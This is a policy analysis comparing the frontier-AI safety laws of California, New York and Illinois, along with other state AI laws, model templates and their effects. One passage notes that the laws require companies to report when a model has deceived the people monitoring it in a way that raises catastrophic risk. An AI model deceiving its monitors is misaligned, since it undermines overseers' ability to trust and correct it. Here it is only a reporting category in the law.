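*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) points out that New York's final text often copies California's directly. The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals and replaces the entire article that the legislature had passed. Its findings open with the claim that New York "is leading the world" in AI innovation, and California's findings contain the same claim about California.

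New York's drafters also left a cross-reference uncorrected. California's law keeps companies' reports on the risks of their internal AI use out of public records, and this exemption cites the transparency section, which contains the reporting duty. New York's drafters moved the duty to a different section, but their exemption still cites the transparency section.

Hochul did not publicly explain why she wanted California's text. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably expected less resistance from the industry. She could not have been relying on results from SB 53, because she signed New York's act 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Illinois lawmakers did not have California's first annual summary of reported incidents, which isn't due until January 1, 2027.

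### Comparing the three laws

Illinois passed SB 315 quickly once work on it resumed, which is easier to do when most of a bill's text already exists. The bill had made no progress since April 2025 when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments to it on May 11, 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

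The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines the two earlier laws, following California's on whistleblower rules and New York's on the incident deadline, penalties and ownership disclosures. It also reproduces a drafting error from New York's law. The New York and Illinois laws both set a penalty for operating a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure, but they never define that term, only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer."

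The table below compares 16 provisions. "Same" means the three laws set the same rule. "Similar" means all three have the provision but differ in the details, and "different" means at least one state lacks it.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 computing operations in training | As in California | As in California | Same |
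| Large developers | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | As in California | As in California | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | As in California | As in California | Same |
| Incidents to report | Four kinds | As in California | As in California | Same |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned | Banned | Same |
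| Published framework | Ten subjects | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten, from 2028 | Similar |
| Report on each new model | Required | Required | Required, with risk summaries that software can read | Similar |
| Reports on risks of internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | As in New York | Similar |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Similar |
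| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Similar |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Similar |
| Complying through a federal rule | Incident reports only | Incident reports only | Whole act, if the federal rule requires audits | Similar |
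| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes | Different |
| Ownership disclosure | No | Every two years | Every year | Different |
| Agency may add reporting duties | No | Yes | No | Different |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 | Different |

Five provisions are the same, seven are similar and four are different. The five that are the same include all those that determine which companies and dangers the laws cover. Dividing the laws more finely would change the count. For example, only New York exempts university research and limits its law to models with a link to the state, while only California and Illinois override local rules on frontier AI. Adding those three provisions would raise the number of differences to seven.

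Leinster and Cobbold's index gives a rough measure of how little variety remains. If the same provisions score 1, the similar ones 0.5 and the different ones 0, the average similarity is 8.5/16, or about 0.53. The index of order 2 is then:

D = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.53) ≈ 1.5

The score of 0.5 is arbitrary, but any value from 0 to 1 would put the index between 1.2 and 1.8. These figures are a little high because the index counts a provision as different for all three states even when two of them match.

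If a company discovers that its model has deceived the people monitoring it in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, it has three days to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. If someone's life is in immediate danger, all three states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's lack of a whistleblower section may matter less than it seems, since Phillips-Robins and Singer note that the state's existing law may already protect these employees. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, in nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* wrongly says that Illinois goes beyond California on this point.

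New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit gives the act a better chance than California's SB 53 of surviving a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade. The Illinois act has no general limit of this kind, so a ruling against California's law on those grounds could also threaten Illinois's but spare New York's.

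### No audit requirement in New York

Published accounts disagree on whether New York requires an audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws* says developers must audit their efforts annually. Davis Wright Tremaine says New York doesn't require independent audits, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* likewise says the Illinois audit has no equivalent in New York.

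The two law firms are right. New York's act mentions outside evaluators only in its transparency section. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could report that none were involved. The act doesn't list failing to hire an auditor among the violations that carry penalties.

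The confusion may come from earlier drafts. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the first version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but the provision met fierce opposition and is not in the signed text.

### How the Illinois audit works

From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A developer that becomes large later has 90 days to comply. The auditor needs experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

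The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks, model reports and public statements, including whether it followed its own framework. The company must provide the relevant documents without redactions, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must describe any material violations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act does not entitle state officials to the full report, because the company can redact trade secrets and security information even when they ask for access.

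Suppose a company's framework promises four tests before each release, but the company skips one to meet a deadline. That would violate the law in all three states. California and New York might never find out unless an employee came forward or something went wrong, but in Illinois an auditor would have a good chance of noticing the missing results.

If the framework had never promised that test, the auditor would have nothing to report. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. He therefore wants outside experts to evaluate the models themselves.

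TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. That concern is reasonable when auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate, but less so when they check whether a company ran the tests it promised. The start date also gives the safety community time to build the necessary expertise, about a year and a half by the estimate in MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

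The audit is the clearest case of a state adding one new requirement to a shared text. Comparing laws that differ in one clause can be useful, but Illinois's law also differs from California's in other ways, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which would complicate the comparison.

### Why companies and lawmakers wanted matching laws

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism." In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that OpenAI would prefer a national law but that states can create a national standard in practice by "passing laws that mirror one another." He says states should share three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that adding more requirements could lead to "policy creep" and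 a patchwork of state laws.

Lehane also says states should continue to serve as laboratories of democracy, but "in areas beyond frontier safety," which in effect asks them not to experiment much on frontier safety. Matching laws would be cheaper to follow, and OpenAI has also tried to influence what they contain. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes a state-by-state campaign for safety laws "that the industry can live with." OpenAI has supported more than the weakest version of these laws, however. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said he was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed the Illinois bill with its audits.

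Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also supported the California and Illinois laws. When it endorsed SB 53, the company said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington," according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

The lawmakers had similar aims. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and Edly-Allen said Illinois was unwilling to wait for Congress. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, though the states have only about 20 percent of the population. A rule shared by all three could therefore act as a national standard.

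Advocacy groups also connected the states. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among the three groups behind SB 53, and the Secure AI Project then worked on the Illinois bill. This fits Tyler and Gerken's argument that national networks, rather than individual states, develop many state policies.

CSIS nevertheless describes the states as laboratories of democracy, because they tried several approaches and only the moderate ones became law. That outcome is evidence about which bills can pass, but not about which laws prevent catastrophes, since SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act never took effect.

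### Bills in other states and later laws

Massachusetts copied California's text in S. 2630 and has since proposed additions. *Senate No. 3224* would add an annual audit and require developers to update their risk reports at least every 180 days. Its audit clause shares 21 consecutive words with the Illinois act, so the drafters copied either the Illinois act or an earlier text that both states used.

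In September 2026, a Massachusetts conference committee was considering a stricter proposal that would address the gap Wisor described by having outside evaluators test the models themselves every four months. Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed the Illinois law, but they disagreed on this proposal. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. OpenAI told the committee that Massachusetts should copy Illinois instead.

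Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, describe Michigan's HB 4668 as closer to the original RAISE Act, with an added requirement for an outside auditor. In mid-2026, CSIS considered the bill far from final approval. Bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and another in Illinois, would have required plans to protect children, which none of the three enacted frontier laws requires.

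Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protections from California's law. The Connecticut protections, in SB 5 of 2026, apply to frontier developers and use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, and large developers must have anonymous reporting channels by January 1, 2027.

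California has since returned to independent evaluation, but without requiring it. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system for approved organizations to assess AI models, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. California's policy on outside review therefore differs from Illinois's, but the two could complement each other, since companies may hire auditors registered in California for their Illinois reviews.

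Congress may adopt Illinois's audit requirement before anyone has tested it. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require the largest developers nationwide to undergo independent audits, according to *What They’re Saying* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If Congress also barred states from adding their own audit requirements, Massachusetts could not try its stricter version.

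## Differences that copying does not explain

Some state AI laws don't seem to belong to any of these bill families. Utah has an office that can relax rules for companies testing AI. In Texas, liability for discrimination by AI depends on what the company intended. Illinois prohibits therapy by AI alone, and Minnesota bans apps that turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. Maryland restricts surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses data about a shopper to set that shopper's price.

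If states are trying different policies independently, these five laws should be among the examples. Their independence is easier to judge if we know whether an earlier text existed, what duty each law adds, and whether other states have followed.

| Law | Earlier text | What is new | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 149 (2024) | State programs for testing financial products | An office that can relax rules for AI companies | A template from ALEC; similar programs in Texas and Delaware |
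| Texas HB 149 (2025) | A first draft close to Colorado's act | Liability that depends on intent | No other state appears to have enacted it |
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Nevada's limits on AI in mental health care | A ban on therapy without a licensed professional | Laws on AI and mental health in states of both parties |
| Minnesota's nudification ban (2026) | Laws against sharing fake nudes | A duty on the apps that make them | Too recent to judge |
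| Maryland's pricing law (2026) | New York's 2025 notice requirement | Limits on the pricing itself | Connecticut and Nebraska passed pricing laws the same year |

All five had some kind of predecessor, and other states soon took up at least three of the subjects. The five are also among the most distinctive of several hundred laws, so they show that original laws exist but not how common such laws are.

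### Utah's AI office and ALEC's template

Utah's 2024 act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", which regulators call a sandbox, where companies can test products under supervision. For example, a company testing software that gives dental advice might have an agreement with the state that limits the test to 500 users and allows 30 days to fix a violation before any fine. The company would still have to follow every rule that the agreement did not change.

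ALEC finalized its *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* five months after Utah's act became law. The model act uses Utah's names for the office and the laboratory, so in this case the template took its design from a state law. The office must review the state's existing AI rules for gaps, but only gaps that leave people exposed to "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable harm." The model act sets a deadline for state agencies to list the AI they use, yet it provides only that each agency "may" make a list.

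The template also has drafting problems that a sponsor would need to fix. Two of its definitions cite section numbers that are off by two, which would happen if someone had inserted two sections late in drafting. An agreement can run for 12 months, with one 12-month extension, but the act expires after a year unless the legislature renews it for another year. If a company signed in the sixth month, its agreement could therefore outlast the office supervising it.

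The ACLU and Brown University study found four bills similar to this template. The chart by Pham and colleagues places them in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah. Two of the four date from 2024, and most legislatures had finished work that year before ALEC finalized its text in August, so those two may be sources of the template rather than copies. If the Utah bill is the state's 2024 act, the study counted a source of the template as a copy.

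Copying an office reduces variety less than copying a rule does, because ten states with identical offices could still relax different rules for different companies and get results that might have little in common. The terms can vary too; Texas, for example, allows tests of up to 36 months. Sandboxes have also been created in states led by either party. The Future of Privacy Forum lists both Texas and Delaware, which Democrats govern, as states that created one in 2025.

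### Intent in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, HB 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove that intent. The act also prohibits developing or deploying AI that is deliberately aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime.

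If an employer carefully tested a hiring tool and the tool still rejected older applicants more often than younger ones, the employer would have needed a defense under Colorado's SB 205. The employer would not need one under the Texas act because it did not intend to discriminate, although federal employment law would still apply.

The act adds less than its title suggests because intentional discrimination was already mostly illegal. Its main practical additions concern enforcement. The attorney general can demand information from companies before filing a case. A company that fixes a violation and follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks has a defense, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The group also points out that the act's restrictions on government use resemble the prohibited practices in the European Union's AI Act, which many Republicans cite as a warning.

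The Texas sponsor's first draft, HB 1709, was much closer to Colorado's act and included a duty of reasonable care. Texas then rejected that shared approach in favor of an intent test. Comparing the two laws could have shown whether a duty of care is too expensive or an intent test is too weak. Colorado repealed its duty before it took effect, however, so only the Texas design is in force.

### Two answers to AI therapy

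Illinois's HB 1806 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for administrative work and for what the act calls "supplementary support," such as keeping records. They can't let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists need the client's consent to use AI to record or transcribe a session.

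Utah's HB 452, also passed in 2025, allows the mental health chatbots that Illinois forbids if the company tells users that they are talking to AI and clearly labels any advertising in the conversation. A company that maintains certain policies for governing its chatbot gains a legal defense. A chatbot that treats anxiety could therefore be legal in Utah but illegal in Illinois, unless its owner persuaded regulators there that it offered self-help rather than therapy.

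These two laws are a better hedge than two unrelated ones. If AI therapy turns out to help people who can't get an appointment, Utah's residents gain and Illinois's miss out. If it turns out to be dangerous, Illinois avoids the harm. The results could therefore depart from expectations in opposite directions, which would make their correlation negative. At r = −0.5, the formula for correlated bets gives:

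k = 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4

The pair would protect the country as well as four independent policies would. The value of r is only illustrative, but few pairs of state AI laws disagree this directly about the same product.

Illinois's limits on AI in mental health care, however, look like a strict version of a common approach. Nevada had passed its own limits about two months earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum found that most health-related AI laws of 2025 stop AI from independently diagnosing patients, choosing treatments or replacing professionals. Babwah Brennen reports that mental health became one of the subjects on which both parties legislated in 2026.

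### Apps that undress people and prices that watch them

Most states already had laws on fake intimate images when Minnesota acted. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* counts at least 46, and offers a template aimed at people who create or distribute the images. Minnesota's 2026 ban applies mainly to the apps that make them. Laws against sharing a fake nude depend on identifying the person who shared it, often after the victim's classmates have seen it. Banning the app could prevent the image from being made, but only if the state can enforce the ban against a company that may be abroad. The two kinds of law can fail for different reasons, so having both adds real variety. Tennessee and Arkansas also go beyond the person who shares an image by regulating AI models.

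Maryland's law on surveillance pricing also goes further than its predecessor, New York's 2025 law, which requires a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. That notice will change little if shoppers ignore it or have nowhere else to shop. Maryland limits the practice itself, so its law doesn't depend on shoppers reacting, but it may also prevent some discounts.

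Connecticut and Nebraska soon followed Maryland. According to Babwah Brennen, both passed laws in 2026 that limit or regulate pricing with AI. Connecticut has a Democratic government and Nebraska has a Republican one.

### The right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) tries to restrict regulators instead of companies. It requires any government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Courts normally reserve a test this strict for laws that limit fundamental rights, while ordinary zoning rules usually need only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose.

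The act defines computing resources broadly enough to include hardware, software, algorithms and networks. It lists some compelling interests: preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, stopping nuisances from data centers, and ensuring that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk policy. The act mainly constrains cities, counties and state agencies. It can't stop a later legislature from passing a stricter law, because one ordinary statute can override another.

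Montana's act also requires anyone who uses "critical" AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to write a reasonable risk management policy. The struck-out words in the official title show that an earlier version required a way to shut the AI down.

That duty may cover very little, because the drafters took the term "consequential decision" from Colorado's SB 205 but left out its definition. Montana's act applies only to AI that makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making one. In Colorado, the term referred to decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. AI that controls a turbine makes no decisions of that kind, so its owner could argue that the duty doesn't apply. A text comparison would connect the two laws, even though Montana's mainly restrains regulation and Colorado's imposed it.

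#### From Montana to a template

ALEC adopted its own right-to-compute bill on August 11, 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes it as essentially identical to Montana's law. The wording is nearly the same, but ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* leaves out the infrastructure duty and imposes no duty on any business. It still lists an infrastructure risk policy among the compelling interests, so a state could require one under another law.

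Montana's text was not wholly original either. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* says the text built on the state's 2023 law protecting a "right to mine" digital currency. Montana's definition of computational resources also begins with the same twelve words as the one in the Cicero Institute's *Model State AI Innovation and Child Protection Act*, a template from February 2025. Either text could have come first, or both could have used an earlier draft.

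Legislators have introduced right-to-compute bills in several states, but few have advanced. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* found similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted 12 bills in nine states by late April 2026, including bills that limit local AI rules in other ways. Only two of the 12 were moving, an Arizona bill and New Hampshire's HB 1124.

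HB 1124 would have made New Hampshire the second state with a right-to-compute law, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. The bill ended in interim study and did not become law (Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026)). In January, the New Hampshire House had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the same subject by voice vote (LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026)). The amendment would have been a much larger step because it would have bound future legislatures.

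Legislators in other states can now see some results of Montana's Right to Compute Act. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of county voters. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports that county commissioners were unsure what they could still regulate. On November 4, 2026, CubCloud AI sued Missoula over a zoning change that blocks data centers in the city (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The court's decision could show how much the act limits ordinary land-use rules. New Hampshire's legislators had to decide in May without that information.

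#### How a template can add variety

A template makes the states that adopt it more alike, but it can also make them differ more from other states. Suppose ten states have no AI law, then five copy a right-to-compute act and the other five copy a high-risk AI law. The states within each group are identical, but the country now has two policies instead of one, and Leinster and Cobbold's index rises from 1 to 2.

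If the ten states would otherwise have written ten unrelated laws, the same two templates would reduce the index from 10 to 2. The effect of a template therefore depends on what its adopters would have done without it. For a small legislature, the likely alternative is often no law. In that case, ALEC's right-to-compute bill could increase variety nationally while making Republican states more alike, but only if at least one state passes it.

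### Two parties, but not two clusters

The four bills that resembled ALEC's AI template came from states with no bills resembling the Workday or Lawyers' Committee templates. That looks like a clean division between two groups, but the numbers are too small to show one. Seven states had matches to the other two templates. If four states were drawn at random from all fifty, the chance of missing those seven would be:

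(43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 54 percent

The party pattern is more convincing. Republicans control the legislatures of all four states with bills like ALEC's. Democrats control six of the other seven, and the exception is Oklahoma, which had a bill like Workday's. If the four ALEC matches were distributed at random among these eleven states, all four would be in states with Republican legislatures only about 1.5 percent of the time. A company's template seems more likely than ALEC's to be used by both parties, although one Oklahoma bill is weak evidence for that.

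Kim found a similar division by subject, with Democratic sponsors focusing on oversight and reducing risk, and Republican sponsors writing more about school curricula, safety and content regulation. Bills with bipartisan sponsors tended to concern data privacy, the health workforce and how agencies carry out policy. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that Democratic states such as California and New York were more likely to require processes, such as risk reports, while conservative states tended to target specific harms, such as child exploitation.

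Counts of introduced bills exaggerate the Democratic share of AI legislation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Democrats introduced more than 75 percent of the AI bills it tracked in 2025, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 percent of those that became law. If nearly all the bills had a Democratic or Republican sponsor, a Republican bill was about twice as likely to pass as a Democratic one. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found a similar pattern in individual states. In the five most common subjects, Texas considered 41 bills and enacted more than a quarter, while New York considered 76 and enacted few.

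If the country had two party clusters, each subject would belong mostly to one party. Several of the busiest subjects don't:

| Subject | Democratic states with laws | Republican states with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Companion and similar chatbots, 2026 | Six states | Eight states |
| AI in health insurance, 2026 | Washington and others | Iowa and others |
| Pricing with AI, 2026 | Connecticut | Nebraska |
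| Sandboxes | Delaware | Texas, Utah |
| Frontier AI | California, Illinois, New York | None |
| Right to compute | None | Montana |

The first three rows come from Babwah Brennen, whose chatbot count is slightly broader than Tobey and colleagues'. Another row could cover fake intimate images, which nearly every state has laws on. Only the last two subjects fit the idea of separate party clusters, and together they cover four states.

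Bills on the same subject can impose different duties. Babwah Brennen notes that chatbot bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and a role for parents. But laws also differ between states governed by the same party. Idaho and Georgia both have Republican governments, yet Georgia's chatbot law requires companies to estimate users' ages in some cases and Idaho's does not.

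Borrowed definitions cross party lines as well. The Future of Privacy Forum found that Colorado's "high-risk" and "consequential decision" framework influenced laws in Utah and Montana, and rules for government AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas. None of these states enacted anything like Colorado's full act.

Party still affects which bills pass. DellaVigna and Kim found that party control had become the best predictor of which states adopt the same policies, and up to 2015, Republican bills on all subjects resembled one another slightly more than Democratic bills did. Neither result is based on AI laws. For AI, party seems to determine a few subjects outright and influence the terms of many others, so the states appear to have more than two approaches but far fewer than fifty.

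Whether one party controls the whole government may matter more than which party it is. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year: 14 of the 23 under full Republican control (about 61 percent), 11 of the 16 under full Democratic control (69 percent), and four of the 11 with divided governments (36 percent). Kim likewise found that bills were more likely to pass when the sponsor's party held both the legislature and the governorship.

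### States that pass nothing

A state without an AI law still has a policy, because its existing laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination continue to apply. It can also serve as a comparison. If chatbot injuries fall equally fast in states with and without chatbot laws, the laws may not be the reason. A measure of how much states differ should therefore include states without AI laws.

Doing so can greatly increase the measured variety. Suppose all 29 states that enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026 had passed exactly the same one. Counting only the laws, the index of order 2 would be 1. Counting the other 21 states as having chosen a second policy gives:

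D = 1 / [(29/50)² + (21/50)²] ≈ 1.95

Most of the 21 states had not chosen a policy, so the result overstates how evenly states are split between the two policies. Four of them, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, had no regular session in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Another ten were still in session on July 1. That leaves about seven states whose legislatures finished their sessions without passing an AI law. With only those seven in the second group, the index falls to about 1.5.

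Some of the four absent states are also among the most active. Texas and Montana both passed AI laws in 2025 that remained in force. Counting only a single year's enactments would make it look as if they had no AI policy, although their policies are two of the most unusual.

Adding inactive states can lower the index as well as raise it. The twelve chatbot laws scored about 1.9 for scope when sorted into groups of five and seven. If the other 38 states count as a third group with no comparable law, the index falls to about 1.6 because most states are now in one group. Analysts should report the variety among laws separately from the share of states that have one.

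Even a legislature that meets and passes no AI bills may not have rejected the policies in those bills. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) used 386 bills from 2025 to look for combinations of conditions that accompanied a lack of enacted bills. The strongest was a weak business environment, followed by a workforce with few highly educated or technical workers. Denford and colleagues suggest that legislatures in such states have fewer experts to consult and face less outside pressure to finish a bill.

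Their other two combinations were wealthy states with Democratic voters, where technology companies may resist regulation, and states where a Democratic governor faces a Republican-leaning public and legislature. The method identifies conditions that occur together, so it can't show that any of them stopped a bill. Denford and colleagues also present several of their explanations as speculation. Still, only some of these explanations involve anyone deciding that a state would be better off without an AI law.

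A recorded decision is better evidence of a deliberate choice. Virginia's governor vetoed a high-risk AI bill that the legislature had passed, and New Hampshire's House voted down the right-to-compute amendment. New Hampshire later sent HB 1124 to interim study, which is harder to classify because legislators may have doubted the policy, wanted to see what happened in Montana, or run out of time.

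## Whether the remaining differences matter in practice

One state's AI law can affect people in states that have passed none. Companies that serve the whole country sometimes follow the strictest large state's rule everywhere, a pattern known as the California effect. When they do, people in states with very different laws can get the same products.

### When one state's rule applies everywhere

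*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two ways European AI rules could spread. In a de facto effect, companies apply the European rules in other markets without being required to. In a de jure effect, other governments pass similar rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because companies that already follow the rules everywhere are likely to lobby other governments to adopt them. OpenAI's campaign for matching frontier AI laws would fit that pattern.

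For the California effect to occur, with companies applying one state's rule nationwide, the state's market must be too valuable to abandon and its officials must be able to punish companies that ignore the rule. The rule must also be compatible with other states' laws. Under those conditions, a company that cares only about profit will apply the rule nationwide when extending it to places that don't require it costs less, including lost sales, than keeping a separate version.

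Showing hourly reminders in states that don't require them might cost a chatbot company $20 million in lost use, while sorting users by state would cost $2 million. The company would then show the reminders only where it must. But if a state required a change to how the company trains its model, making a separate version could require a second training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company would probably make the change for everyone.

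Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, makes the same distinction using a California law on how farmers raise pigs, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. Farmers could in theory keep pigs raised for California separate from the rest, but AI developers do not train their leading models state by state. Frazier concludes that states should regulate how people use AI within their borders and leave model development to the federal government.

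| Requirement | Can a company limit it to one state? |
|---|---|
| A change to model training | No, unless it trains a second model |
| A published safety framework | No, because anyone can read it |
| An incident report to a state agency | Yes |
| Chatbot reminders and age checks | Yes, by the user's location |
| Explanations for rejected job applicants | Yes, by the location of the job or applicant |

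Frazier's argument is weaker against the frontier laws that states have passed, since these mostly require documents and reports, not particular ways of training a model. They can still have national effects if a company finds a danger while writing its report and fixes it in the only version of the model it sells.

Some evidence suggests that developers use one compliance program for several AI laws. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a single Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets both California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring (2026) advises developers to run one program for California, New York and Illinois. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest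 common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with Europe's privacy law. However, the last two sources offer legal advice and a forecast, and no study appears to have measured how often companies apply one state's AI rules in other states.

### Losing the comparison group

Researchers usually judge a state law by comparing what happens there with what happens in similar states that lack it. The comparison fails if the law changes the product in both places. When companies extend a fraction f of the law's effect to the other states, the difference between the two groups is:

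measured effect = (1 − f) × true effect

If a chatbot law reduces injuries by 20 percent where it applies, and companies apply enough of the same changes in other states to reduce injuries there by 18 percent, comparing the two groups of states would show a difference of only two percentage points. The law could therefore look ineffective because injuries also fell in states without it.

Differences between states also stop protecting the country from one state's mistake. Brandeis valued state experiments because they posed no risk to the rest of the country, but a harmful training rule in one large state could make models worse for everyone. If every company complied nationwide, the rule's effects would be perfectly correlated across all fifty states, and the country would be running only one independent experiment even though 49 states had passed nothing.

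State comparisons remain useful for rules that companies apply locally. Colorado will require employers to give rejected job applicants an explanation from January 2027, and employers have little reason to offer one in states that don't require it. States can therefore learn the most from one another about regulating hiring, schools or health care, where the people affected and the companies' duties are both local.

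### Audits in Illinois but not in California

From 2028, Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, which California's law does not. This is one of the largest differences on paper between the two states' frontier laws. But Crowell & Moring points out that the Illinois act applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in effect means every major developer, including those based in California.

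If an auditor found that a company had skipped a promised safety test, the company might run the test, discover a flaw and fix it. Californians would get the corrected model on the same day as people in Illinois, so a comparison of the two states would show no benefit from the audit, even if it had prevented a disaster.

Researchers could instead compare each developer before and after 2028, but its models would also be changing for many other reasons, and the number of known violations might rise because someone had started looking for them. Researchers could also compare large developers with those below the law's revenue threshold of $500 million. However, Brookings, a think tank, describes a concern that companies could hold their revenue or computing power just under the limits. Companies on either side of the threshold might then differ in more than whether they had an audit.

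Illinois requires developers to publish a high-level summary of each audit, which California's attorney general can also read. Evidence that a company had broken its own safety framework could help California enforce SB 53, which also requires companies to follow their frameworks. California may therefore get much of the benefit of the audits without requiring them, which gives its legislators less reason to copy the Illinois rule.

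California's new registry of AI auditors could also influence the Illinois audits if companies hire auditors who qualify in both states. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2029, only people on the registry may conduct AI audits needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

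### The same text under different enforcers

Differences between state laws can stop mattering in practice when a company complies with a single standard nationwide. Even identical laws, however, can affect companies differently if states enforce them differently. If a company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a state will detect a violation and collect a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $10,000. At a 20 percent chance, it is $200,000. That twentyfold difference is far larger than the threefold difference between California's maximum penalty of $1 million and New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations.

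No state appears to have brought a case under a frontier AI law yet. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the following month a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it when releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, had warned that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

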